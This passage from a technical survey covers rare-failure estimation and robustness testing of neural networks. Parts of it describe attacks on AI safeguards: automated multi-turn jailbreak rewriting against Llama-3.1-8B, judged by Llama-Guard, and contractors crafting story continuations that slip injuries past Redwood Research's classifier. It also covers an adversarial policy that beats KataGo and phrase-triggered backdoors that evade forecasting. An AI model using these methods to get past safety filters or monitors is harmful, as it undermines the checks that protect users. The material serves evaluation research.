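A tester can estimate the probability of a rare event with fewer samples by breaking it into a series of more common events. Suppose one input in ten has a margin below 0.8, one in ten of those has a margin below 0.5, and one in ten of those fails. The probability of failure is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each of the three fractions.

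Webb and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks with an existing statistical method, adaptive multi-level splitting. It works as follows for a uniform distribution:

1. Draw N inputs from the ball and calculate their margins. Start the running estimate at 1.
2. Set a level at the margin that the lowest tenth of the inputs reach, or at zero if that margin is negative.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs at or below the level. If the level is zero, stop and report the result.
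4. If the running estimate is below a threshold chosen in advance, stop and report zero.
5. Discard the inputs above the level, then copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
6. Move each copy M times. Each move proposes a small random change and accepts it only if the new input is in the ball and its margin is still at or below the level.
7. Return to step 2 with the moved inputs.

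The moves in step 6 form a Markov chain, in which each position depends only on the previous one. With enough moves, the copies should spread over all the inputs below the level. The threshold in step 4 stops the algorithm from running forever on a robust network, which has no failures to reach.

For a violation probability of 10^−10, the algorithm needs about ten levels. With 1,000 inputs and 100 moves per level, that takes a million evaluations of the network. If the inputs at each level were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 30%. In practice the copies are related to one another, so the error is somewhat larger. Plain sampling would need about 110 billion draws to reach a standard error of 30%.

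A nonzero estimate always comes with at least one counterexample, which proves that the network is not robust. An estimate of zero proves nothing.

### Results on trained networks

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification was feasible on this network, and it showed that 172 of the 500 properties tested had counterexamples. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 moves per level, splitting gave the right answer for all 500. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the counterexamples to eight of the properties with the rarest failures. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

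On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the estimates agreed with those from five billion plain random samples wherever failures were common enough to compare. For MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, but CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input dimensions, needed more moves. On the CIFAR-100 network, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and again agreed with plain sampling. Estimates for the rarest failures are harder to check. They stabilized as the number of moves increased, which is reassuring, but every run could have missed the same region.

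The researchers also tracked an MNIST network while training it to be provably robust at ε = 0.1, with the threshold set at e^−250, or about 10^−109. Training lowered the violation probability at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. Robust accuracy cannot show such a change for an image that already has a counterexample.

### When the levels lead nowhere

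Splitting works only if the margin falls as inputs approach the failure. In the ten-dimensional flat-margin network, there is only about a 0.01% chance that any of 1,000 random inputs lands on the slope. If none does, every input has a margin of exactly 1. The algorithm sets the level at 1, and because all the inputs are at or below it, the running estimate stays at 1. The algorithm then moves the inputs around the box, and the next round begins in the same way. The level can fall only if 100 of the 1,000 inputs are on the slope at the end of a round, so in practice the algorithm never finishes.

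This would be worse if the program broke ties by keeping a random tenth of the inputs and multiplied the running estimate by 0.1 each time. The estimate would soon fall below the threshold, and the program would report zero without having made any progress.

Webb and colleagues state conditions that exclude this case. The share in step 3 is one tenth only if the margins are all different, and the proof that the estimate is right on average assumes that the margin has a continuous distribution.

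However, the method can fail even when both conditions hold. In the sloping version of the flat-margin network, which adds the first coordinate x₁ to the margin, the first level is about 0.92 and the later ones fall towards 0.9. The inputs gather in a thinner and thinner strip next to x₁ = −0.1, far from the dip. The running estimate drops tenfold each round and eventually falls below any threshold, so the algorithm returns zero, although the true violation probability is about 5 × 10^−11.

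Perfect sampling at each level would have revealed the dip. After six levels, the inputs with margins below the level fill a millionth of the box, and about 4% of them are in or around the dip. But all the copies are in the strip, and no number of small moves can take them across the box, because every input on the way has a margin above the level.

Importance sampling, the method that Bai and colleagues study, can also overlook a separate failure region. It draws from a different distribution that produces failures often, then weights each failure to correct for the change. Suppose the input is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the network fails above 5 and below −5. The violation probability is 5.7 × 10^−7. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred at 5, about half the draws fail, and a few thousand are enough to measure the failures above 5. But each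 draw has about a 10^−23 chance of falling below −5. The estimate will be 2.9 × 10^−7, half the true value, and the tester will not be able to detect the error from the sample.

Bai and colleagues avoid this by using exact optimisation to find a centre for every part of the failure region. Their method covers piecewise linear networks with normally distributed inputs. The optimisation resembles exact verification, so it probably becomes impractical at similar network sizes.

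### The CLEVER score

Another way to extrapolate from random samples is to estimate m/L, the distance within which a margin of m and a slope limit of L rule out any failure. A proven value of L is often far too high for a large network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L from gradients at random points in the ball (*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2018), and they call the resulting estimate of m/L the CLEVER score.

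The calculation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest and smallest values in a sample. It draws many batches of points and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a highest possible value, to these maxima and uses that value as L. For the cat image with a margin of 1.1, a fitted maximum of 20 gives a score of 0.055. The method can handle large ImageNet networks, which few exact verifiers could handle at the time.

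Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In his counterexample, an ordinary, fragile network first rounds each input number to a multiple of 1/255. The output then changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant, although the rounding has barely changed the network's behaviour.

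CLEVER is meant for functions whose slope is limited, which rules out functions with jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. This limits the slope, but the narrower the ramps are, the less likely a random point is to land on one. Rounding errors can also make gradients vanish, and in either case the tester gets a good score with no warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for people who know how the network works. Such a person can ignore the rounding when calculating gradients, as attackers do with their smooth substitutes. The researchers tried this on a large ImageNet network, using 100 images and the runner-up class as the target:

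| Change made to each image first | Average CLEVER score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack found counterexamples at an average distance of 0.206. All the scores were lower, as lower bounds should be, and neither form of masking raised them.

This answers the staircase example but not the broader objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that a tester who knows about the masking can work around it, and his concern was with testers who don't know. The flat-margin network has no rounding step to ignore, and its gradients are correctly zero outside the slope. The ImageNet experiment used 200 batches of 1,024 points for each estimate. If the same number of points were sampled in the ten-dimensional box, the chance that any would land on the slope is about 2%. If none did, CLEVER would rate the whole ball as safe,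 although the nearest counterexample is only 0.06 from the centre.

Webb and colleagues go further and say the score is often higher than the distance to a known counterexample. They cite Goodfellow for this, but his paper gives a constructed example and no measurements. In Weng and colleagues' tables, the average scores are well below the attack distances, though averages could hide individual images where the score is higher.

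### Sampling inside a verifier

Random samples can also help a verifier that cannot finish a proof. A verifier that uses relaxation needs a range for the input to every hidden unit, and the ranges it can prove are often much too wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) runs random inputs through the network and uses the lowest and highest values observed at each unit. These ranges are narrower, so the final bounds are tighter.

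In a small example with two inputs, the true output ranges from −33 to 18.9. Bounding each unit separately gives bounds of −56 to 32, and a standard relaxation gives −42 to 24.3. When the relaxation uses ranges estimated from 10,000 samples, it gives −34.4 to 24.2.

The observed ranges are never too wide and usually too narrow, because a sample rarely includes the most extreme inputs. Marzari and colleagues therefore use extreme value theory to widen each range, based on the gaps between the most extreme observations. If the chance of error at each end of each range is p, they claim an overall confidence of at least 1 − 2mp for a network with m hidden units.

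The method was added to α,β-CROWN and tested on benchmarks from the 2022 and 2023 verifier competitions, with a stated confidence of at least 99%.

| Benchmark | Instances | Robust, standard proof | Robust, sampled ranges | Left open, standard proof | Time, standard proof | Time, sampled ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 15 | 21 | 6 | 1,430 s | 426 s |
| CIFAR-10 with lighting changes | 72 | 69 | 71 | 2 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
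| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), one property | 45 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Two-input test networks | 32 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |

The sampled version gave an answer for every instance. On the last two benchmarks, it reported as many robust instances as the exact proofs did, which is some evidence that it is rarely wrong. But the most important cases are the eight extra instances it called robust, and nobody knows the correct answer for those.

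The stated confidence also depends heavily on the extrapolation, which assumes that the extreme values follow the predicted pattern. The networks in the second benchmark have about 45,000 units, so an overall confidence of 99% requires the chance of error at each end of each unit's range to be about one in nine million. The ranges come from 350,000 samples, which are too few to support such a small chance of error without that assumption. The method is therefore a form of heuristic verification, even though it runs inside a sound verifier.

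### Choosing a better score than the margin

In the flat-margin network, the input to the unit that creates the dip is 0.02 − maxᵢ |xᵢ − 0.07|. Unlike the margin, this hidden value changes throughout the box, and it rises steadily as the search approaches the fault. If multi-level splitting used it in place of the margin, the surviving inputs would close in on the dip, and the algorithm would reach a probability of 10^−10 in about ten levels. However, a tester would have to know which value to follow.

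In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to learn a suitable score from data. They represent each input as a list of internal values from a network, and collect these lists for known failures and successes. A "ruler" then scores a new input by how close its list is to those of the failures. For example, one ruler measures how far the new list lies along the line from the average success to the average failure. The rest of the method is standard multi-level splitting, which engineers call subset simulation.

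Five rulers were tested on 100 MNIST images, with a million plain random samples per image as the reference. The average failure probability was 0.40% for both the reference and the rulers, and 0.96% for traditional subset simulation. The average error per image was about 400 to 500 times smaller with the rulers than with traditional subset simulation.

The test does not show that the method can measure very rare failures. The method used between 661,000 and 715,000 evaluations per image, almost as many as the reference. At a failure probability of 0.4%, 700,000 plain random draws already give a standard error of about 2% of that probability.

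Wang and colleagues also estimated how often users would get the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce unsafe text. They assumed that a fraction η of users attack the model with an automated method that rewrites its prompts over several turns. A second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers, and the rulers used its internal values. For η of 0.001 or more, the best ruler's estimates were within 2.6% of the reference on average. The reference itself was uncertain by about 28%, so the agreement may be partly luck.

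For a different style of attack, recalibrating the method with labelled examples reduced the error from about 42% to 2.9%. The error also depended on the choice of measure. One that had worked well on MNIST gave an error of 57% on the language model.

These events are rare mainly because of the assumption about users. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and multiplying by the assumed η = 0.001 gives a probability between 5 × 10^−5 and 2.5 × 10^−4. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about kinds of failure that the attacks never produced. The method also needs labelled failures to build or calibrate its score, so it cannot start from a search that found none.

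Under its assumptions, *SCARCE* guarantees at most a 5% chance that its estimate is 20 or more times the true probability. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, which are the concern for safety. The paper's appendix nevertheless calls the reported probability a valid upper bound.

### Rare behaviours of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Wu and Hilton studied a more precisely defined problem. They estimated the chance that a small language model would output a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given prompts drawn from a fixed distribution. Their importance sampling looks for prompts that make the token likely, then corrects for how rare those prompts are. Wang and colleagues point out that a tester must retune the sampling for every behaviour.

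Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal values on ordinary prompts. This was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. But extrapolation doesn't need a prompt that produces the token, so in principle such a method could detect a failure like the one in the factoring network, where no search can produce an example.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than its developers tested. For each test query, they estimate the chance that the model responds with a given behaviour. They then use extreme value theory to predict how the highest of these chances grows with the number of queries.

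For example, suppose the highest chance of failure on any single query is 10^−6 among 100 queries, 10^−5 among 1,000 and 10^−4 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the highest chance among a million queries will be about 1%. A test of 10,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found no failures.

The forecast extrapolates a trend from the test queries, so it assumes that later queries come from the same source and that the most dangerous ones are extreme versions of those already tested. A backdoor that requires an exact phrase could violate the second assumption. If no test query contains the phrase or anything close to it, the backdoor may not affect the measured probabilities at all.

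### Accidents and attackers

A low violation probability limits how often accidental disturbances will cause failures. If the probability is below 10^−9 for every image, a system that handles 100 million images a day, with disturbances from the stated distribution, will fail on average no more than once every ten days. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be.

The bound also applies to an attacker who can only try random inputs from that distribution. If the bound is 10^−9, a million tries find a failure with a probability of at most 0.1%. The bound does not cover an attacker who uses the gradient. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, counterexamples fill less than 10^−165 of the box, but a single gradient step finds one. For that network, multi-level splitting with Webb and colleagues' threshold of 10^−109 would return an estimate of zero.

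Failures can be very rare and still lie close to the input. By the half-space calculation, lowering the error rate in Gaussian noise from 1% to 10^−10 moves the nearest error only from 2.33 to 6.36 standard deviations away.

Even without an attacker, a modest change in the input distribution can make the bound useless. Suppose the tester samples uniformly from a box with 3,072 input dimensions, but the real disturbances are uniform over a box 10% narrower in every dimension. Each input in the smaller box is then about 10^140 times as likely as the tester assumed. The network could therefore fail on every input in the smaller box even if the violation probability in the larger box is only 10^−100.

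Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable where there is an effective adversary, in which case the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more. They recommend it when inputs arise by chance, or when some counterexamples are unavoidable and the developer needs to know how common they are.

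## Deciding which counterexamples count

A counterexample disproves the stated property but may not matter in use. The property assumes that the network could receive any point in the region and that the original label is correct for every point. But a counterexample may be an implausible input, correspond to no real input, or have a different correct label. A tester therefore has to judge each counterexample before reporting it as a fault.

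### Implausible inputs

Ordinary programs often check their inputs. For example, a square-root function can reject a negative number. But a classifier of animal pictures names an animal even when given a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's list. A valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered picture of a dog may look nothing like a photograph and still be recognisable as a dog.

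In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used software to judge whether images were valid. They examined three programs that alter images until a network makes a mistake, while trying to activate as many of its hidden units as possible. The networks classified digits from MNIST or from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

They judged tests with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from the code. A VAE trained on the classifier's own training images usually rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. For MNIST, Dola and colleagues set the cut-off where it best separated digits from pictures of clothing. For SVHN, they used CIFAR-10 photographs instead of clothing. They counted any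 test below the cut-off as invalid.

By this measure, 42% of the tests were invalid on average, including every test from one of the three programs. But the figure depended on the generative model used to check validity. On three MNIST networks, the VAE rejected 36% to 46% of the tests from a program called DLFuzz, and on a fourth it rejected fewer than 1%. A different generative model rejected all of DLFuzz's tests on all four networks.

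Riccio and Tonella compared such judgements with those of people. They showed each image from five test generators to two of 220 paid assessors, who chose a label or answered that none applied. They left out images whose validity the two assessors disagreed about. They also ran two automated validators, Dola and colleagues' VAE and a similar program called SelfOracle. Overall, the validators accepted 84% of the tests and agreed with the assessors 78% of the time. On some sets of tests they were badly wrong:

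| Test generator and dataset | Valid, Dola and colleagues' VAE | Valid, SelfOracle | Valid, assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 37% | 85% | 100% |
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 35% | 35% | 81% |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 0% | 1% | 61% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 60% |

DeepJanus redraws house numbers in black and white. People can often read them, but they look very different from the colour photographs used to train the validators. Sinvad's ImageNet pictures have the opposite problem, because their textures are familiar but don't form a recognisable object. The VAE did worst on DeepXplore's digits. Of the 93 images the assessors agreed about, it rejected 65 that they could read and accepted all 18 that they could not.

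The 42% figure therefore probably overstates how many tests a person would reject, but the human study was small. It used only 20 images per generator for ImageNet, and every test for a given dataset started from the same class, either the digit 5 or pizza depending on the dataset.

### Changed labels

A valid image may no longer belong to its original class. Among the SVHN tests that Riccio and Tonella's assessors found valid, an average of only 38% still showed the original digit, 5. For tests generated by Sinvad, the share was 9%. Most of its convincing house numbers showed other digits, so a network was often right to stop classifying them as 5.

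Sinvad can move far from the original image, so the network's new label may be correct. This is less common in small perturbation balls, but Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found it there too in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined its counterexamples. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label. The expert may accept more than one label, since a badly written digit can look like both a 0 and a 6.

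Judging thousands of images by hand takes a long time, so a group of other classifiers replaced the expert. A label was acceptable if at least three of the nine classifiers for MNIST, or at least four of the 13 for CIFAR-10, predicted it. If no label had enough votes, the requirement was lowered.

The group judged 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) to be false positives on one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, and 12 of 615 (2%) on one CIFAR-10 network. Across all the networks and values of ε they tested, they judged 5.7% of the MNIST counterexamples and 3.4% of the CIFAR-10 counterexamples to be false positives.

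The researchers then checked the counterexamples for those two networks by eye. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real failures, and 44 of the 647 supposed failures were false positives. The true total was therefore 79 false positives, or 11.4% (the paper prints 12.86%, which does not match its counts). The group of classifiers had recognised only 35 of these, and only 8 of the 35 false positives on CIFAR-10. Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, several classifiers may have accepted the same wrong label.

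Afzal and colleagues also changed the property being verified. They used the group to decide which labels were acceptable for the original image, then had the verifier look for a point in the ball where the network gave a different label. If the group accepts both 4 and 9 for an untidy digit, only another label, such as 8, counts as a failure. This version is less vulnerable to shared adversarial errors because the group labels only the original image. But if the group accepts a wrong label for that image, the verifier will miss real failures with that label.

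The two searches on the MNIST network gave these results for the same 993 images, with the false positives counted by eye:

| Result | Standard property | Guided by the group's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 294 | 307 |
| Real failure found | 616 | 660 |
| Only a false positive found | 79 | 22 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 4 |

The guided search found 44 more real failures, so many of the images with a false positive must also have had a real failure in the same ball. The verifier missed these failures because it stopped once it had a counterexample. Discarding the 79 false positives without searching again would have left 377 images (38%) with no known failure. The guided search reduced this to 333 (33.5%).

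### Points that no input produces

Every point in a perturbation ball around an image is close to some image that a file could store. With text, a separate network called the embedding function first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the same label throughout a box of such lists, but most lists in the box do not come from any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap.

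Researchers studied two classifiers that could act as filters in front of a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other medical questions. They represented each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, placed a box around each relevant sentence in the training data, and measured the share of boxes that ERAN, an incomplete verifier, could prove. They also produced thousands of reworded or misspelt versions of the sentences and counted how many fell inside any of the boxes.

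| Boxes | Proved, robot questions | Rewordings inside, robot questions | Proved, medical questions | Rewordings inside, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Fitted to rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

With the smallest boxes, the verifier succeeded on nearly every medical question, but the boxes held only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings, so the proofs were correct but covered almost nothing a user might type. Boxes ten times wider have 10^30 times the volume and contain many more sentences, but the verifier can verify very few of these boxes.

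For the last row, Casadio and colleagues embedded several rewordings of each sentence, rotated the space so that boxes would fit more closely, and drew the smallest box around each set of rewordings. These boxes contained at least as many rewordings as the wide ones and were easier to verify. Training the classifiers to resist attacks within such boxes and using the complete verifier Marabou raised the proved shares to 45.12% for robot questions and 82.24% for medical ones.

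The table counts rewordings in all the boxes, including those the verifier did not prove. In a later experiment, which used a language model for some of the rewordings, the researchers counted only the proved boxes. At best, these contained 21.65% of the rewordings of robot questions and 70.6% of those of medical questions. The percentages may be lower for real users' rewordings, because the researchers used the same rewording methods to shape the boxes and to produce the test sentences.

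A box can also contain a sentence that belongs to the other class, and the proof then guarantees the wrong answer for that sentence. The researchers looked for such cases among rewordings of irrelevant sentences and found them in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes. One was "You a chump", in a box meant for questions about being a robot. But this count leaves out relevant sentences that lost their meaning when reworded. Two annotators checked 50 of the language model's rewordings of robot questions. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other 24%.

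The gap also makes counterexamples hard to judge. There is no general way to run an embedding function backwards, so a tester who finds a failing point in the box usually cannot tell which sentence would produce it, or whether any would. The tester can try many rewordings to see whether one lands close enough to fail, but if none does, such a sentence may still exist.

### Searching only among plausible inputs

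Instead of discarding implausible points afterwards, a tester can try to keep them out of the search. Dola and colleagues did this by adding the VAE's judgement to the quantity that the search maximises:

new objective = original objective + λ × reconstruction probability

The reconstruction probability measures how well the VAE can rebuild the image, and λ sets its weight. The search still changes individual pixels, but it keeps an image only if the network misclassifies it and the VAE classifies it as valid. From the same 200 starting images, this search produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same VAE guided the search and judged the results, so the experiment does not show that people would have found more of the tests valid.

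An on-manifold attack changes the latent code instead of the pixels. The manifold is the set of plausible inputs, which researchers picture as a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, carried out the attack as follows:

1. Train a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so that changing the code should not change the true label.
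2. Encode the test image x as a code z.
3. Search for a change ζ to the code that maximises the classifier's loss on the decoded image, L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), where f is the classifier, dec the decoder and y the correct label. No entry of ζ may exceed 0.3 in size.
4. Decode z + ζ to get the adversarial image.

The third step is PGD with the decoder placed in front of the classifier. Stutz and colleagues used 40 iterations and five restarts. On handwritten characters, the resulting changes looked meaningful, such as an 8 losing its tail, whereas ordinary adversarial perturbations looked like noise.

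To measure how far ordinary adversarial examples are from plausible images, they also made a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. The images showed the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of shape. For each ordinary adversarial example, they looked for the closest image that this process could have produced. It was nearly always the original image, so the attack had moved almost at a right angle to the manifold.

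Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew and test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except on networks trained on adversarial examples. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply test errors that a search finds. The two kinds of attack therefore measure different things, and robustness to one is little evidence of robustness to the other.

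A decoder followed by a classifier is one larger network that takes a code and returns a label, so existing verifiers can in principle check a region of codes just as they check a box of pixels. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Toledo and colleagues introduced distribution-based falsification and verification, the first method to use a model of the environment to direct both the search for failures and the verification towards meaningful inputs.

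*VeriFlow* (2024) applies the idea with a flow model, a generative network that can also run backwards, so each image has its own code. The verifiers ERAN and Marabou both finished the verification tasks within seconds, although Marabou was up to 70 times slower. The guarantee covers the images the model produces from the chosen region of codes, and these images may differ from those a camera would produce.

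Whether a search finds the dip in the flat-margin network can depend on the generative model. Suppose that all ten coordinates of every real input are equal, and that a decoder has learned to turn a single number z into the point (z, z, …, z). The dip then lies between z = 0.06 and z = 0.08, a tenth of the range from −0.1 to 0.1. One random start in five lands on the slope, compared with about one in ten million when the search covers the whole box. Now suppose instead that the decoder has learned to give the first two coordinates opposite signs. The search can then never reach the dip, so the tester misses a real fault if real inputs sometimes have ten equal coordinates.

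### Whether to discard implausible counterexamples

Dola and colleagues consider invalid tests a waste of effort because developers have to sort through them, and fixing the failures they reveal does little to improve the network's performance on the inputs it was built for. Invalid tests can also make testing look more thorough than it is. In one comparison, 100 valid tests activated 69.2% of a network's units, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%.

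This argument assumes that nobody chooses the inputs. An attacker who uploads an image file can set every pixel, and the result need not resemble the training data. Riccio and Tonella accept this distinction and consider tests with pixel noise more relevant to security than to checking normal operation, since such noise rarely occurs unless a camera malfunctions.

Stutz and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Ordinary adversarial examples do lie off the manifold, as those who would discard them argue. But better accuracy on plausible images does not remove them, so a tester who searches only on the manifold learns almost nothing about the attacks most likely to succeed. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) makes the related criticism that generative models capture the features of an image but easily filter out small changes to individual pixels, even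 though the changed image should keep its original label.

Stutz and colleagues learned latent codes of ten numbers for images of handwritten characters with 784 pixels. Their decoder can produce at most a ten-dimensional surface, which has no volume in the space of images, so searching the codes misses almost every point in an ordinary perturbation ball. A flow model avoids this limit because its code is as long as the image, but restricting the search to its more probable images still leaves out the others.

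Discarding implausible points is easier to justify when there is no attacker, but a generative model is an unreliable way to identify them. It usually learns from the same data as the classifier, so it tends to have the same gaps. If no training photograph shows a road sign covered in snow, the classifier has not learned to read one, and the generator is unlikely to produce one. Both validators rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house-number images, although people could read most of them. A search that relied on either validator would have skipped the rejected images and any failures among them.

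Whether an implausible counterexample matters therefore depends mainly on who supplies the inputs. Searching through a generative model is a useful addition to an ordinary attack because it can find meaningful changes far outside a small ball around the original input. It cannot replace the ordinary attack when an adversary controls the input.

### A procedure for sorting counterexamples

A tester can sort the results of a search in this order:

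1. Turn the point into something the deployed system can receive, such as an image file with whole-number colour values or a written sentence, and run the system on it. If the failure disappears, the point violates the mathematical property but is not yet a failure of the system. Keep it anyway for checking verifiers. If no matching sentence turns up, record the point as undecided.
2. Establish who could supply the input. If an attacker can submit any file, do not discard a point for being unlike the training data. If all inputs come from a sensor, ask people who know the setting whether it could produce this one, including when it is dirty or faulty.
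3. Ask at least two people which labels they would accept, without showing them the network's answer. Discard the counterexample if the answer is among those labels. If they cannot give the input any label, the network has no correct answer to miss, and the question becomes whether it should have rejected the input.
4. After discarding a counterexample, search the same region again, this time excluding the acceptable labels or the impossible inputs. Until that search finds a real failure or a verifier rules one out, count the region as undecided.
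5. Report the original number of counterexamples, the number discarded at each step, and who made the judgements.

If there are too many counterexamples to check by hand, people can judge a random sample. If 11 out of 100 turn out to be false positives, the estimated share is 11%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. An automated validator can help decide which images to look at first, but it should not discard any by itself, given its errors on DeepXplore's digits.

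The factoring network from the section on hidden failures shows why the second step matters. An image that encodes the two secret primes still causes the failure when stored as a file, and people would give it the original label. If the system reads only from its own camera, the failure does not matter in practice, because the camera would almost never produce such an image by chance. If the system accepts uploaded files, anyone who learns the primes can trigger the failure.

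## Checking inputs far from the test data

Judging counterexamples helps only where someone has searched for them. Most robustness checks search small balls around test inputs, but a deployed system mostly receives inputs outside those balls.

### What the balls leave out

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the robustness radius of an input as the largest distance within which the network's label stays the same. Global robustness requires a radius above some limit δ at every input that a person can recognise and the network classifies correctly. Local robustness requires this only for a chosen set of inputs, such as a test set. By 2020, researchers had verified only a weaker global property, which ignores the correct label, on networks with a few dozen units.

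At ε = 8/255, the balls around all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images fill less than 10^−3,689 of the space of possible images. Most of that space is noise that no camera would record, so this figure exaggerates how much the balls leave out. But ordinary changes also move images outside their balls. If a camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, the pixels along a sharp edge can change by far more than 8 levels out of 255.

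A randomly chosen test set still supports a conclusion about the average. If a verifier proves the property for 70% of 10,000 random images, it could very likely prove it for 69% to 71% of new images from the same source. This doesn't show whether the property holds for kinds of input too rare to appear in the test set. If one input in 100,000 is of a certain kind, 10,000 random inputs have a 90% chance of including none.

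### Two systems that did well on ordinary inputs

The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversarial policy, a second program trained to beat KataGo. The adversary steers the game until KataGo has a group of stones in a closed ring, then captures the ring. Such positions are unusual in games between strong players, so KataGo's results in those games gave little warning of the weakness.

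Letting KataGo search further ahead did not remove the fault, as the adversary could beat KataGo even when it used ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned the strategy and used it to convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 search steps per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this adversary too. Another retrained adversary then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 steps per move.

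These win rates were lower than the original attack's against an undefended KataGo, so the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The newer attacks still used rings, but with different shapes inside them. People handle all these shapes easily. A test that replayed only positions from the earlier attack would have missed the new failures.

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a similar problem in text. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier rejected any continuation in which someone was injured. The team set the classifier so strictly that it rejected more than half of continuations.

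On random story openings, about 0.003% of the continuations that passed the first classifier still described an injury. Finding one by random sampling would have meant labelling about 30,000 examples, which would have cost around $10,000. Contractors using software that helped them rewrite the text found a failure every 13 minutes, for about $8 each. They could write any continuation, including ones the language model would almost never produce.

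The team then trained the classifier on several thousand of these failures:

| Measure | Before this training | After this training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries among accepted continuations, random openings | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Contractors' time to find a failure | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

These rates correspond to about three failures and two in 100,000 random examples, a difference too small to show whether training helped. The contractors took longer to find failures after training, but still found them easily. The team later called its first description of the results too positive. The 0.002% rate is the relevant figure if only the language model writes the continuations, but if someone is trying to get an injury past the classifier, the 26 minutes matter more.

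### When the source of inputs changes

A mathematical bound limits how much the average loss, or risk, can rise when the inputs come from a new source:

new risk ≤ old risk + ρL.

Here ρ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move for their distribution to match the new one. L is a limit on how fast the expected loss changes with the input. The bound also assumes that the rule connecting inputs to correct labels stays the same. If the old risk is 5%, ρ is 0.02 and L is 2, the new risk is at most 9%.

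The bound quickly becomes useless on the flat-margin network. Let the loss be 1 minus the margin, clipped to between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, so L is 100. If all the old inputs are at the origin, the old risk is 0. Moving them all by 0.01 raises the bound to 1, the highest possible loss, even though the actual loss stays at 0 until the inputs have moved by more than 0.05.

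Shifts between real sets of images can be much larger. Brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 5.54. If the loss can go from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.5, L is at least 2, and the bound on the risk is at least 11, even though the risk cannot exceed 1.

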